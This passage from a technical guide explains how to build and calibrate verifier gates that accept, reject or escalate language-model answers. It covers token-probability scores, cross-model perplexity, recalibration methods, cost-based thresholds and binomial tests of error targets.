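The continuous score is clearly better at picking a winner here, but the jump from 12 to 77 correct rankings exaggerates the difference, since tossing a coin for each tie would have given the ordinary judge about 56. The ordinary judge never ranked the wrong attempt first, whereas the 20-level score did so 23 times. For a gate, a tie can be a useful warning that the verifier can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

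Some models don't return token probabilities, so in a second experiment Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare two attempts and explain its reasoning, then passed the explanation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and calculated the score from Gemini's probabilities. With one evaluation, this method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. But 10.9% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, which counted as failures. Settling them by coin toss would have raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's scores to about 80.4%. With 16 evaluations, the same adjustment gives 81.6% for GPT-5.5's scores and 81.2% for the combined method, so on this test the extra model broke ties no better than chance.

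When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, using the method to choose among them raised the share of solved tasks from 83.1% to 86.5%. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have solved 92.1%. The method evaluated each comparison eight times on each of three criteria, for a total of 24 evaluations per comparison.

All of these tests involve picking a winner. For a gate, a continuous score lets a developer place the cut-off almost anywhere, whereas a pass/fail verdict offers only one. The robotics results are the closest evidence of how well the scores rate a single attempt. The average gap between a reward model's scores and human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72 when the researchers used expected scores averaged over eight evaluations. They didn't measure how many answers above a given cut-off were wrong, and a pairwise accuracy of 78% can't be converted into that figure.

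### Disagreement between models

A second model can provide a signal without writing a verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give a verifier the question and the generator's answer, then record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. The verifier only processes existing text, which takes much less compute than generating new text.

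Their main measure is cross-model perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

Suppose a user asks when the United States entered the Second World War and the generator answers "1942". If the answer is a single token and the verifier assigns it a probability of 2%, its perplexity is 1/0.02, or 50. If the verifier assigns "1941" a probability of 90%, the perplexity of that answer is about 1.1. A second measure, cross-model entropy, is how spread out the verifier's probabilities are at each position, regardless of which token the generator chose.

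Gorbett and Jana tested both measures on pairs of small open models. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives averages over pairs in which the verifier was at least five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

| Signal | Multiple choice | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
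|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Verifier's probability of "Yes, correct" | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Verifier answers the question itself | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Variation among ten generator samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Asking these small verifiers whether an answer was correct worked barely better than chance, but the probabilities they assigned to the answer's tokens were informative. On multiple-choice questions, perplexity computed from those probabilities did almost as well as having the verifier answer the question itself. It did much worse on mathematics, perhaps because the verifier reads the working first, which may lead it to assign a high probability even to a wrong final number.

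The last row is semantic entropy. The generator answers ten times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the signal is high when the answers fall into many groups. It takes the most compute of any signal in the table.

Disagreement fails as a signal when both models lack the same knowledge. On trivia questions with a source text, the generator Mistral-7B and the verifier Qwen-7B differed in accuracy by only one percentage point. The verifier's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, meaning that wrong answers tended to have lower perplexity than right ones. The generator's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847 on the same questions. Perplexity can also be high for a correct answer in unexpected wording, such as "Britain" where the verifier predicted "the United Kingdom".

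These results come from seven models with at most eight billion parameters, and every verifier was at least as accurate as its generator. The results may not carry over to a cheap verifier checking a much stronger generator. The signal is "label-free" because it can be computed without known correct answers, but a developer still needs some to learn what error rate goes with a perplexity of 50.

### What model providers return

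Several of these signals depend on information that providers often withhold. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities (logprobs) only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't allow it either, according to OpenAI's reasoning guide. Getting token probabilities from the GPT-6 family therefore requires using a less capable model with reasoning off.

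Support for logprobs has also varied between model versions. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers quoted an error stating that reasoning models don't support logprobs, although GPT-5.1 returned some. One developer found that a GPT-5.1 request without a second setting could succeed but return no probabilities. Software that reads a missing probability as zero would reject or escalate answers for no good reason.

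Kwok and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.7 among the models that return no token probabilities. They got the 20 most likely tokens at each position from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with Google's models, access to these probabilities can depend on the interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that this interface didn't yet support them. Before designing a gate around token probabilities, a developer should send a test request to the exact model and interface the gate will use.

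Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns a model's full reasoning. OpenAI provides a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a different model writes the summary and current models omit it by default. Customers of both companies pay for the hidden reasoning tokens. A summary can help a person understand a verdict, but it may leave out the doubtful step that a gate should detect.

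Open models don't have these restrictions. A developer who runs one can see its full reasoning and every token probability, including the probabilities it assigns to text another model wrote, which are needed to compute cross-model perplexity.

If the best available verifier is a closed model, the simplest substitute for token probabilities is to run it several times and use the share of passes as the score. Eight passes in ten runs give a rough score of 0.8, at ten times the cost of a single verdict. Asking the verifier to state a score costs less but produces more ties. Kwok and colleagues' two-model arrangement also works, although their results give little reason to prefer it to repeated scores from the stronger model.

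A verifier can also list the evidence for its verdict, such as the sentence in a source that supports a claim, which software or a person can then check. The prompt should ask for this evidence rather than the model's internal reasoning because, according to Anthropic, several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce that reasoning in the reply. The gate would have to treat such a refusal as a failed call.

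### Evidence that arrives later

After the gate acts, users may edit an answer, complain about it, or ask the same question again. Reviewers may overturn the verifier's verdict on an escalated answer. These events are easy to record and sometimes reveal a fault that every earlier check missed, but they expose only some of the errors.

In the first section's worked example, the gate accepts 8,850 answers, 300 of them wrong. If users report one wrong answer in ten, the company receives 30 valid complaints, which suggests an error rate of 0.3% when the true rate is 3.4%. The unreported errors are also likely to be the convincing ones, which the verifier tends to miss too. Counting edits also misses some errors, but it can wrongly count correct answers as errors too, because people rewrite them to change the tone or add a detail.

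Reviewers' decisions are more reliable, but they normally cover only escalated answers. If reviewers overturn 40% of the verifier's rejections, the verifier is rejecting many correct answers. The overturn rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers the verifier accepted, because no reviewer saw them. To find those, someone has to run strong checks on a random sample of accepted answers.

### Why common dashboard figures don't measure accuracy

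Escalation rate, average score and verifier agreement are easy to plot every day because computing them doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. For the same reason, they don't measure accuracy.

The escalation rate depends on the gate's rule as well as on the answers. Bachar and colleagues applied two rules to the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A rule based on the margin between the top two probabilities escalated 90 answers, while one that combined several signals escalated 20. Across nine models, each with exactly 45 wrong answers in its test set, a rule based on the top probability escalated between 2% and 54% of cases, depending on the model.

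The error rate among accepted answers can also grow while the escalation rate stays steady. In the worked example, the gate escalates 11.5% of answers. Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 83.75% and the mistakes become more convincing, so that *f* rises from 30% to 55%. The gate still escalates 11.5%, but the error rate among accepted answers rises from 3.4% to 10.1%.

The average score has the same weakness. It rises when the answers improve, but also when the generator's mistakes become more convincing. Changing the verifier can raise it too, as Bachar and colleagues saw when reasoning made their model more confident. Even if the average stays at 0.9, the score may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

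Agreement between verifiers shows only how consistent they are with each other, and the nine judges in Kohli's study were sometimes unanimous and wrong. Agreement can also rise for a bad reason, such as a developer replacing one verifier with a model trained on the other's outputs.

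## Turning the verifier's score into a probability that the answer is correct

A verifier score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being correct. The score may be the probability a model assigned to the word "correct", or the output of a reward model trained to rank answers to the same question, and neither necessarily matches the share of answers that are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a reward model trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers. After its scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, only 47% of the answers that scored 0.90 were correct.

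A score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, about 60% of those scored 0.6, and so on. A gate needs calibrated scores to balance the risk of a wrong answer against the cost of escalating, as Chow's rule does.

### Comparing scores with results

A reliability table shows whether a score is calibrated. It groups a sample of answers by score and compares each group's average score with the share that the strong check marked correct. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity every answer in a group has the same score.

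| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.05 |

This verifier is overconfident at its highest scores. If a gate accepted only answers scored 0.95, 15% of them would be wrong, three times the 5% expected from the score.

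Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.105.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead because it covers all answers, while a gate depends mostly on the scores near and above its cut-off. Overestimates and underestimates within a group also cancel out. In small groups, the share of correct answers can differ from the average score by chance. If a group has 20 answers, each with a score of 0.9 and a 90% chance of being correct, the share correct will typically miss 90% by about seven percentage points, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

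### Calibrated but useless

In the table, 680 of the 1,000 answers are correct. A verifier that gave every answer a score of 0.68 would have an ECE of zero, but a gate using those scores could only accept all the answers or none. Such a verifier has no sharpness, because it never gives a score closer to 0 or 1.

Two other measures expose the problem. AUROC, which the previous section introduced, is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Ties count as half, so a verifier that gives every answer the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Poor calibration and poor separation of correct from wrong answers both raise the Brier score, so lower is better.

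| Score used | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.105 | 0.183 | 0.755 |
| Share correct in the answer's group | 0 | 0.171 | 0.755 |
| 0.68 for every answer | 0 | 0.218 | 0.5 |

The overconfident raw score is more useful than the perfectly calibrated constant. Replacing each score with the share of correct answers in its group fixes the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order.

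Real judges can differ in the same way. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for FuturixAI, compared the company's judge with an ordinary one built on the same base model. FuturixAI's judge has an extra output layer trained to choose among options, while the ordinary judge's score comes from its token probabilities. After each was calibrated on 100 labelled answers, the two had almost the same ECE, 0.058 and 0.059. But FuturixAI's judge had an AUROC of 0.809 and a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.709 and 0.222 for the ordinary judge. Giving every answer the same probability, which requires no judge, would have produced a Brier score of about 0.25, only a little worse than the ordinary judge's.

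### Logistic and isotonic recalibration

Recalibration converts raw scores into probabilities using labelled answers. The logistic method, also called Platt scaling, has two parameters:

probability = σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*)

Here *s* is the raw score, logit(*s*) is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. The parameter *b* moves all the probabilities up or down. An *a* below 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and an *a* above 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most likely.

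Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted *a* and *b* for both of their judges on the same 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. They got *a* = 1.036 and *b* = −0.556 for FuturixAI's judge, and *a* = 0.718 and *b* = −0.799 for the ordinary one. A raw score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.197, so the calibrated probability, σ(2.197*a* + *b*), is 85% for FuturixAI's judge and 69% for the ordinary one.

Isotonic recalibration assumes only that the probability of being correct never falls as the score rises. Suppose 100 labelled answers score 0.6, 100 score 0.7 and 100 score 0.8, and the shares correct are 55%, 50% and 70%. The first two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both scores 52.5%. It can correct distortions that the logistic curve can't follow if there are many labels, but it tends to fit chance variation if there are few. If the ten highest-scoring answers all happen to be correct,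 it gives that group a probability of 100%. Merging also gives different scores the same probability, which leaves fewer places to set a cut-off.

Neither method makes a weak verifier better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Agnihotri and Kapoor had their ordinary judge assess individual steps of mathematical solutions, calibrating it on 100 labelled solutions cut its ECE from 0.211 to 0.015, but its AUROC stayed at 0.940. Logistic recalibration would turn a score with an AUROC near 0.5 into roughly the same probability for every answer.

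### A trust score from database checks

A verifier's score can come from database lookups instead of a language model. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that extracts checkable claims from an answer, such as a molecular formula or a formation energy, and looks them up in scientific databases. Its trust score is the share of checked claims that pass.

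On 958 answers, the trust score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the generators' stated confidence. That confidence averaged 87%, while 83% of the answers were correct. Neither signal had been recalibrated, and recalibrating the stated confidence might have lowered its ECE to match the trust score's. The comparison also doesn't show which signal better separates right answers from wrong ones, since assigning 83% to every answer would have given a lower ECE than either.

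The researchers then recalibrated the trust score on half of their data and tested it on the other half (484 answers). ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.060 with the logistic method and to 0.088 with the isotonic method. The isotonic method had few distinct scores to fit, because most answers contained only a few checkable claims. The logistic method's Brier score was 0.111, whereas giving every answer the same probability would have scored about 0.154, so the trust score carried information about individual answers.

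### Adding a second signal

To separate right from wrong answers better, a gate needs more information than one score. A logistic model can combine several signals and return a single probability. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, used this one:

probability = σ(β₀ + β₁*u* + β₂*g*)

Here *u* is the verifier's raw score and *g* is sample agreement, the share of GPT-4o-mini's four other answers to the same question that match the one under review. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ weight the two signals, and β₀ is the intercept.

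Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's labelled answers give β₀ = −4, β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 4. An answer has a verifier score of 0.9, and three of the four other samples match it, so *g* is 0.75. The sum is −4 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.75 = 1.7, so the estimated probability that the answer is correct is σ(1.7), or about 85%. The table shows other combinations.

| Verifier score | Matching samples | Sum | Probability correct |
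|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 of 4 | 2.7 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 3 of 4 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0 of 4 | −1.3 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0 of 4 | −3.4 | 3% |

The verifier's score and the agreement between samples conflict in the third and fourth rows. With a score of 0.9 but no matching samples, the probability that the answer is correct is only 21%. With a low score but all the samples matching, it is 65%, and most gates would still escalate the answer. Agreement has the larger effect under the fitted coefficients. Going from no matches to four multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, while raising the verifier's score from 0.2 to 0.9 multiplies them by only about 8. With a more accurate verifier, or a generator that often repeats its mistakes, the verifier's score could have the larger effect.

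The model also assumes that the weight of each signal doesn't depend on the value of the other. This may be wrong when the two signals conflict. If four samples match but a capable verifier gives the answer a low score, the question may be one that misleads the generator every time, in which case agreement should count for much less. A developer can add a term for the product of the two signals, but fitting it requires labelled examples of such conflicts, which may be rare. With only a handful of examples, it is safer to escalate every strong conflict than to rely on the formula.

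In Hajihashemi and Shen's experiment, the second signal was badly needed because the two small verifiers gave even wrong answers to mathematics problems an average raw score of about 0.83 or 0.84. The full system accepted, without a strong check, 16% of the wrong answers to those problems, while baselines that used only one of the verifiers accepted 77% and 58%. It also rejected 19% of the correct answers, up from about 8%. The full system both added agreement and switched between the two verifiers, and the researchers didn't test these changes separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from agreement.

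### Features that repeat each other

A new feature helps only if it adds information that the others lack. Suppose a verifier can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" and assigns "correct" a probability *p*. When *p* is above one half, the margin between the two verdicts' probabilities is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so it adds no information to *p*. The chemistry trust score has the same problem when an answer contains a single checkable claim, because the score is then either 0 or 1 and, as Polat and colleagues note, repeats the verifier's flag.

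Partial overlap between signals is more common. If the generator verifies its own answer by solving the problem again, the match rate and the agreement among samples both measure how often the same model reaches the same answer. Multiplying the odds by *t*/*f* for each signal would count much of that evidence twice. Fitting one logistic model to both signals avoids this by dividing the weight between them.

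With many overlapping features and few labels, however, the division of weight among features becomes unstable. The model may give one feature a large positive coefficient and its near-copy a large negative one, which fits the labelled answers by chance and fails on new ones. The content-moderation system from the previous section therefore uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. Bachar and colleagues then converted the output into a probability with logistic or isotonic recalibration.

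Their results show that signals based on the model's probabilities overlap, and that adding other kinds of signal can help. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the top probability, the margin and the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) each predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.835. Fitting these together with the model's stated confidence and its "inconclusive" replies raised the AUROC to 0.935. The estimated cost of reviews and missed errors fell to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. For GPT-4o, the combination raised AUROC only from 0.905 to 0.906, although the cost still fell from $74 with the best single signal to $51.

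On videos in 12 languages, the gains were less consistent. Combining the signals lowered AUROC from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For two of the nine models, following the combined model's advice cost more than trusting every decision. The video test sets contained only 45 errors each, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers also balanced their data by removing many correct decisions. A model trained on data balanced this way will underestimate how often answers are correct unless it is recalibrated on the normal mix of correct and incorrect decisions.

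The simplest test of a new feature is to fit the model with and without it and compare Brier scores on labelled answers that were not used to fit either version.

### A router that uses verifier scores

*R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) combines a verifier's scores with other signals. At each step of a task, a small AI agent proposes five actions, and a verifier made of hand-written rules scores them. A small neural network, the router, receives 15 features, including the average, spread, best and worst of the five scores, the agent's token probabilities, and how far the task has progressed. The router estimates the probability that the task will fail if the small agent continues, and passes the step to a stronger model when that probability is too high.

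The table gives averages over four small models on three sets of tasks: programming (HumanEval+), household tasks described in text (TextWorld), and command-line work (TerminalBench).

| | HumanEval+ | TextWorld | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's AUROC | 0.856 | about 0.78 | 0.508 |
| Router's ECE | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.162 |
| Success, small model alone | 91.9% | 64.6% | 81.1% |
| Success with router | 94.3% | 98.2% | 93.3% |
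| Steps escalated | 0.6% | 41.7% | 33.9% |

How well a verifier's score predicts correctness can depend on the kind of task. On HumanEval+, the verifier runs a quick test of the code, and its scores separated successful attempts from failed ones well. On TerminalBench, it only searches the terminal's output for error messages or phrases such as "all tests passed". Its scores there did no better than chance, averaging 0.406 for successful attempts and 0.398 for failed ones.

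The router still improved results on TerminalBench. The AUROC of 0.508 comes from averaging the verifier's scores over a whole attempt, while the router uses the five scores for the current step. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, a router given only the verifier's features escalated 20.7% of steps, and 94.8% of tasks succeeded. Given only the entropy features, it escalated a similar 18.7% of steps, but only 87.6% of tasks succeeded. The individual scores seem to contain information that averaging removes.

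This comparison is flawed because Hemadri and colleagues blanked out the other features without retraining the router. On TextWorld, blanking the verifier's features reduced success to 62.6%, slightly below the small models' average with no help, even though the router escalated a fifth of the steps. The blanks themselves probably distorted the router's decisions. A fair test would refit the router for each set of features.

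The researchers also proved a limit on how much more a system pays per step when it uses estimated probabilities instead of the true ones, provided it sets its cut-off from the costs of escalating and of failing. The extra cost is at most the penalty for a missed failure multiplied by the average error in the estimated probability. If a missed failure costs $10 and the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the extra cost is at most 50 cents per step.

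### Fitting the model on the generator's own errors

Hemadri and colleagues finished training the small agent, then used its failures to train the router. The same should apply to a gate, because all its coefficients depend on the generator. β₀ depends on the generator's accuracy, the weight of the verifier's score depends on how convincing the generator's mistakes are, and the weight of sample agreement depends on how often it repeats them.

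If only the share of correct answers changes, each answer's odds of being correct change by the same factor as the overall odds. In the first section's example, one generator is right 90% of the time and another 60%, so the overall odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six. If an answer from the first generator has a calibrated probability of 95%, its odds are 19 to 1. The same score for an answer from the second generator means odds of about 3.2 to 1, or 76%. In the logistic model, the correction lowers β₀ by the natural logarithm of 6, about 1.8, and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. But it works only if the distribution of scores stays the same among correct answers and among wrong answers. When Rajput and colleagues switched to a stronger generator, its mistakes were harder to catch, so the whole logistic model would have needed refitting.

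A verifier sometimes stays calibrated when the generator changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judges on answers from four older models, then used them on 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B. The ECE of FuturixAI's judge rose from 0.048 on the calibration answers to 0.074 on the new ones, while the ordinary judge's rose from 0.062 to 0.141. Both judges underestimated how often the new generator was correct. But on problems that this generator usually fails, FuturixAI's judge overestimated, predicting that 28% of the answers were correct when 17% were. It still ranked those answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

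A change in the share of correct answers probably explains much of this. In the calibration set, 36% of answers were correct, while Qwen3-1.7B solved 72% of a standard set of mathematics problems even before training. On the hard problems, well below 36% of answers were correct.

### Changes in the verifier or the questions

The calibration must be refitted for each new verifier, even one that seems almost identical to the last. Agnihotri and Kapoor's two judges shared a base model and a prompt, but a raw score of 0.9 meant an 85% chance that the answer was correct for one judge and 69% for the other. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. The ordinary judge's scores depended on whether "correct" or "incorrect" was listed first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the calibration may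 fail unnoticed, so a developer should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one.

New kinds of questions can do the same damage. The table shows FuturixAI's judge on five subjects, with the calibration fitted only on mathematics.

| Subject | ECE | Share correct when the raw score is above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.048 | 87% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 0.074 | 94% |
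| Following instructions | 0.075 | 91% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.088 | 76% |
| Programming | 0.142 | 74% |

If a gate accepted all answers with raw scores above 0.9, 6% of the accepted answers would be wrong in one subject and 26% in another. The judge reads code without running it, so it can't detect faults that appear only on unusual inputs. Refitting on 100 labelled programming answers lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.142 to 0.090, but a test that runs the code would address the cause of the error.

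Calibrating on questions from a different subject can be worse than not calibrating at all. Calibrating on mathematics questions made the ordinary judge's ECE worse in all four other subjects. For instruction following, it rose from 0.199 to 0.300.

A developer should keep a separate reliability table for each main type of question, because overestimates in programming and underestimates in mathematics could cancel out in a combined table. About 100 labelled answers per type are often enough to refit the two logistic parameters, provided they include a reasonable number of wrong answers, but the developer needs a second labelled set to check the result. Some systems, including Hajihashemi and Shen's, refit automatically as new labels arrive. When a type of question is too new to have labels, there is no basis for estimating a probability, so the gate should escalate those answers until someone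 has checked enough of them.

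## Setting the thresholds and testing them before launch

Once a gate has a calibrated probability that each answer is correct, the cut-offs follow from the expected losses of accepting, rejecting and escalating. Suppose accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 20, rejecting a correct one has a loss of 5, and escalating to a strong check has a loss of 1. If an answer has probability *q* of being correct, the expected loss is 20(1 − *q*) for accepting it, 5*q* for rejecting it, and 1 for escalating it.

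| Probability correct | Accept | Reject | Escalate | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.10 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |

Accepting is cheaper than escalating when 20(1 − *q*) is below 1, so the gate should accept above 0.95. Rejecting is cheaper when 5*q* is below 1, so it should reject below 0.20 and escalate everything in between. In general:

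accept above 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a wrong acceptance)

reject below cost of a check / cost of a wrong rejection

The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the costs. If the strong check cost 2 units, the gate would accept above 0.90 and reject below 0.40. At 4 units the two thresholds meet at 0.80, and at any higher cost the gate should never escalate.

These formulas assume that the strong check is always right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) drops that assumption and subtracts the reviewer's error rate from the accept cut-off. If 3% of answers are still wrong after review, the accept cut-off falls from 0.95 to 0.92 because escalation prevents fewer errors. Including the remaining errors raises the cost of an escalation to 1 + 0.03 × 20, or 1.6, which also raises the reject cut-off to 0.32.

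### The two-threshold theorem

Kiyani and colleagues proved that if the score is calibrated, no other way of using it can achieve a lower total of strong checks and weighted errors than the best rule with two cut-offs. This assumption is strict, because the calibration must be exact at every score, on the questions and generator that the gate will be used with.

Their penalties apply to the gate's error rates rather than to individual mistakes. A penalty of 2 on *f* amounts to 20 per wrong acceptance when 10% of answers are wrong, but only 5 when 40% are. If the generator got worse in this way and a developer kept the penalty at 2, they would unintentionally lower the accept cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80. Setting a penalty per mistake avoids this.

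The theorem comes with a formula for the lowest achievable cost per answer. With the costs above and *W* for the verifier's score, it is:

cost = average of min{1, 20(1 − *W*), 5*W*}

The formula shows how much a sharper verifier can reduce the average cost. If 90% of answers are correct and a calibrated verifier scores every answer 0.9, escalating every answer has the lowest average cost, at 1 per answer. If another calibrated verifier scores 90% of the answers 0.99 and the rest 0.09, the gate accepts the first group and rejects the second. The average cost falls to 0.225, without any strong checks.

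On the MATH problem set, Kiyani and colleagues measured sharpness as the average distance of the scores from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. When DeepSeek-Chat scored GPT-4o-mini's answers, sharpness fell from 0.467 on easy problems to 0.358 on the hardest ones, and AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.74. Both declines mean that hard problems need more escalation.

Sharp scores can still be badly calibrated. On the easy problems, 92.2% of the answers were correct and the verifier's Brier score was 0.089. Giving every answer a score of 0.922 would have produced a better Brier score, 0.072. The verifier ranked the answers well, so the likely fault is overconfidence. A gate should recalibrate such scores before applying the cut-offs.

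*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works out how overconfidence affects the accept cut-off. If every probability is 0.05 too high, a cut-off of 0.95 accepts answers whose true probability of being correct is as low as 0.90. With the costs above, accepting an answer at 0.90 costs 2 on average, twice as much as escalating it.

Their experiments also give a good reason to keep the cut-off in software, which applies it consistently. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked each model whether to act on it or escalate. Without being told the costs, GPT-5-mini escalated half of its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while for GPT-5-nano the figure was 91%. When they told Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right cut-off, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%.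 With reasoning switched on as well, it reached 78.8%.

### A cost rule and an error target

Many companies start from a target instead, such as "at most 5% of accepted answers may be wrong". This is looser than accepting only answers that score above 0.95, because it limits the average error rate across accepted answers rather than the chance of error in each one.

Suppose a gate accepts 900 answers that each have a 99% chance of being correct and 100 that each have an 80% chance. About 29 of the 1,000 are wrong, which easily meets the target. But accepting one of the 100 doubtful answers costs 4 on average, while escalating it costs 1. It makes sense to choose the cut-offs from the costs and require the finished gate to meet the target as well.

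The threshold may not meet the limit in practice, because the probabilities came from a model fitted to a limited number of labels. The developer can check this by testing the threshold on new labelled answers.

### The binomial test

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the candidate rules before looking at the test labels, for example "accept above 0.93", "accept above 0.95" and "accept above 0.97".
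2. Apply each rule to the labelled answers, and count the answers it accepts (*n*) and the wrong ones among them (*e*).
3. Calculate the chance of seeing *e* or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly the target, α.
4. Pass the rule if that chance is no more than 5%, divided by the number of candidate rules.

The chance in the third step is a one-sided binomial probability:

chance = Σ from *i* = 0 to *e* of C(*n*, *i*) α^*i* (1 − α)^(*n* − *i*)

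If the target error rate is 5%, a gate with exactly that error rate would make 15 errors on average in 300 accepted answers. It would make eight or fewer 3.4% of the time and nine or fewer 6.5% of the time. A single rule therefore passes only if it makes eight errors or fewer, an observed error rate of at most 2.7%.

The gate in the first section's worked example usually fails this test, even though only 3.4% of the answers it accepts are wrong, which is comfortably within the target. It fails because it averages about ten errors in 300 accepted answers. The table shows its chances of passing with more labels, and what happens if it is one of 20 candidate rules.

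| Accepted answers tested | Errors allowed, one rule | Chance of passing | Errors allowed, 20 rules | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 31% | 5 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 79% | 31 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 83 | 97% | 73 | 76% |

The counts include only accepted answers. This gate accepts 88.5% of answers, so testing 1,000 accepted answers takes about 1,130 labels. Failing the test means only that the labels don't yet show that the gate is good enough.

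Dividing the 5% by the number of rules is called the Bonferroni correction. Without it, a developer who tried 20 rules, all slightly worse than the target, could expect one of them to pass by luck. The correction is valid even when the rules overlap, as cut-offs on the same score do. Its guarantee also applies to the particular rule that goes into use, whereas some other methods only bound the error averaged over many hypothetical repeats of the calibration. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains this difference.

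The developer can test the rejected answers the same way, by comparing the share that are correct with the limit the company has set.

### When labels are scarce

A rule needs a minimum number of accepted answers to pass, even if none of them are wrong. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) gives this minimum as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the target error rate and δ is the allowed chance of wrongly passing a rule. For a 5% target, the minimum is 45 answers if δ is 10% and 59 if δ is 5%. With 20 rules and a δ of 5%, it rises to 117.

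A few hundred labels are often too few. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) had 60 to 350 answered cases available in its tests, and a rule could meet a 5% error target only if its observed error was below about 2% to 3%. In four of six runs with a Qwen model, no candidate passed.

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) found a less obvious danger in small tests. The 5% or 10% (δ) limits how often the whole procedure passes a bad rule, and tests in which no rule passes count as successes. If δ is 5% and the developer has so few labels that a rule passes in only one test out of ten, the guarantee allows half of the rules that pass to be worse than the target.

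Balaji simulated this with a known true error rate. In one setting with 78 labelled answers, the test passed a rule in 0.4% of 20,000 attempts, and 69% of those rules exceeded the target. In another setting, where more than half of the attempts passed a rule, 0.3% of the passing rules exceeded it. The excess was usually small, at 4% to 12% of the target, but a pass on a small sample is still suspect when passes are rare. Before labelling anything, a developer can calculate the chance of passing, as in the table above, and plan to label more answers if it is low.

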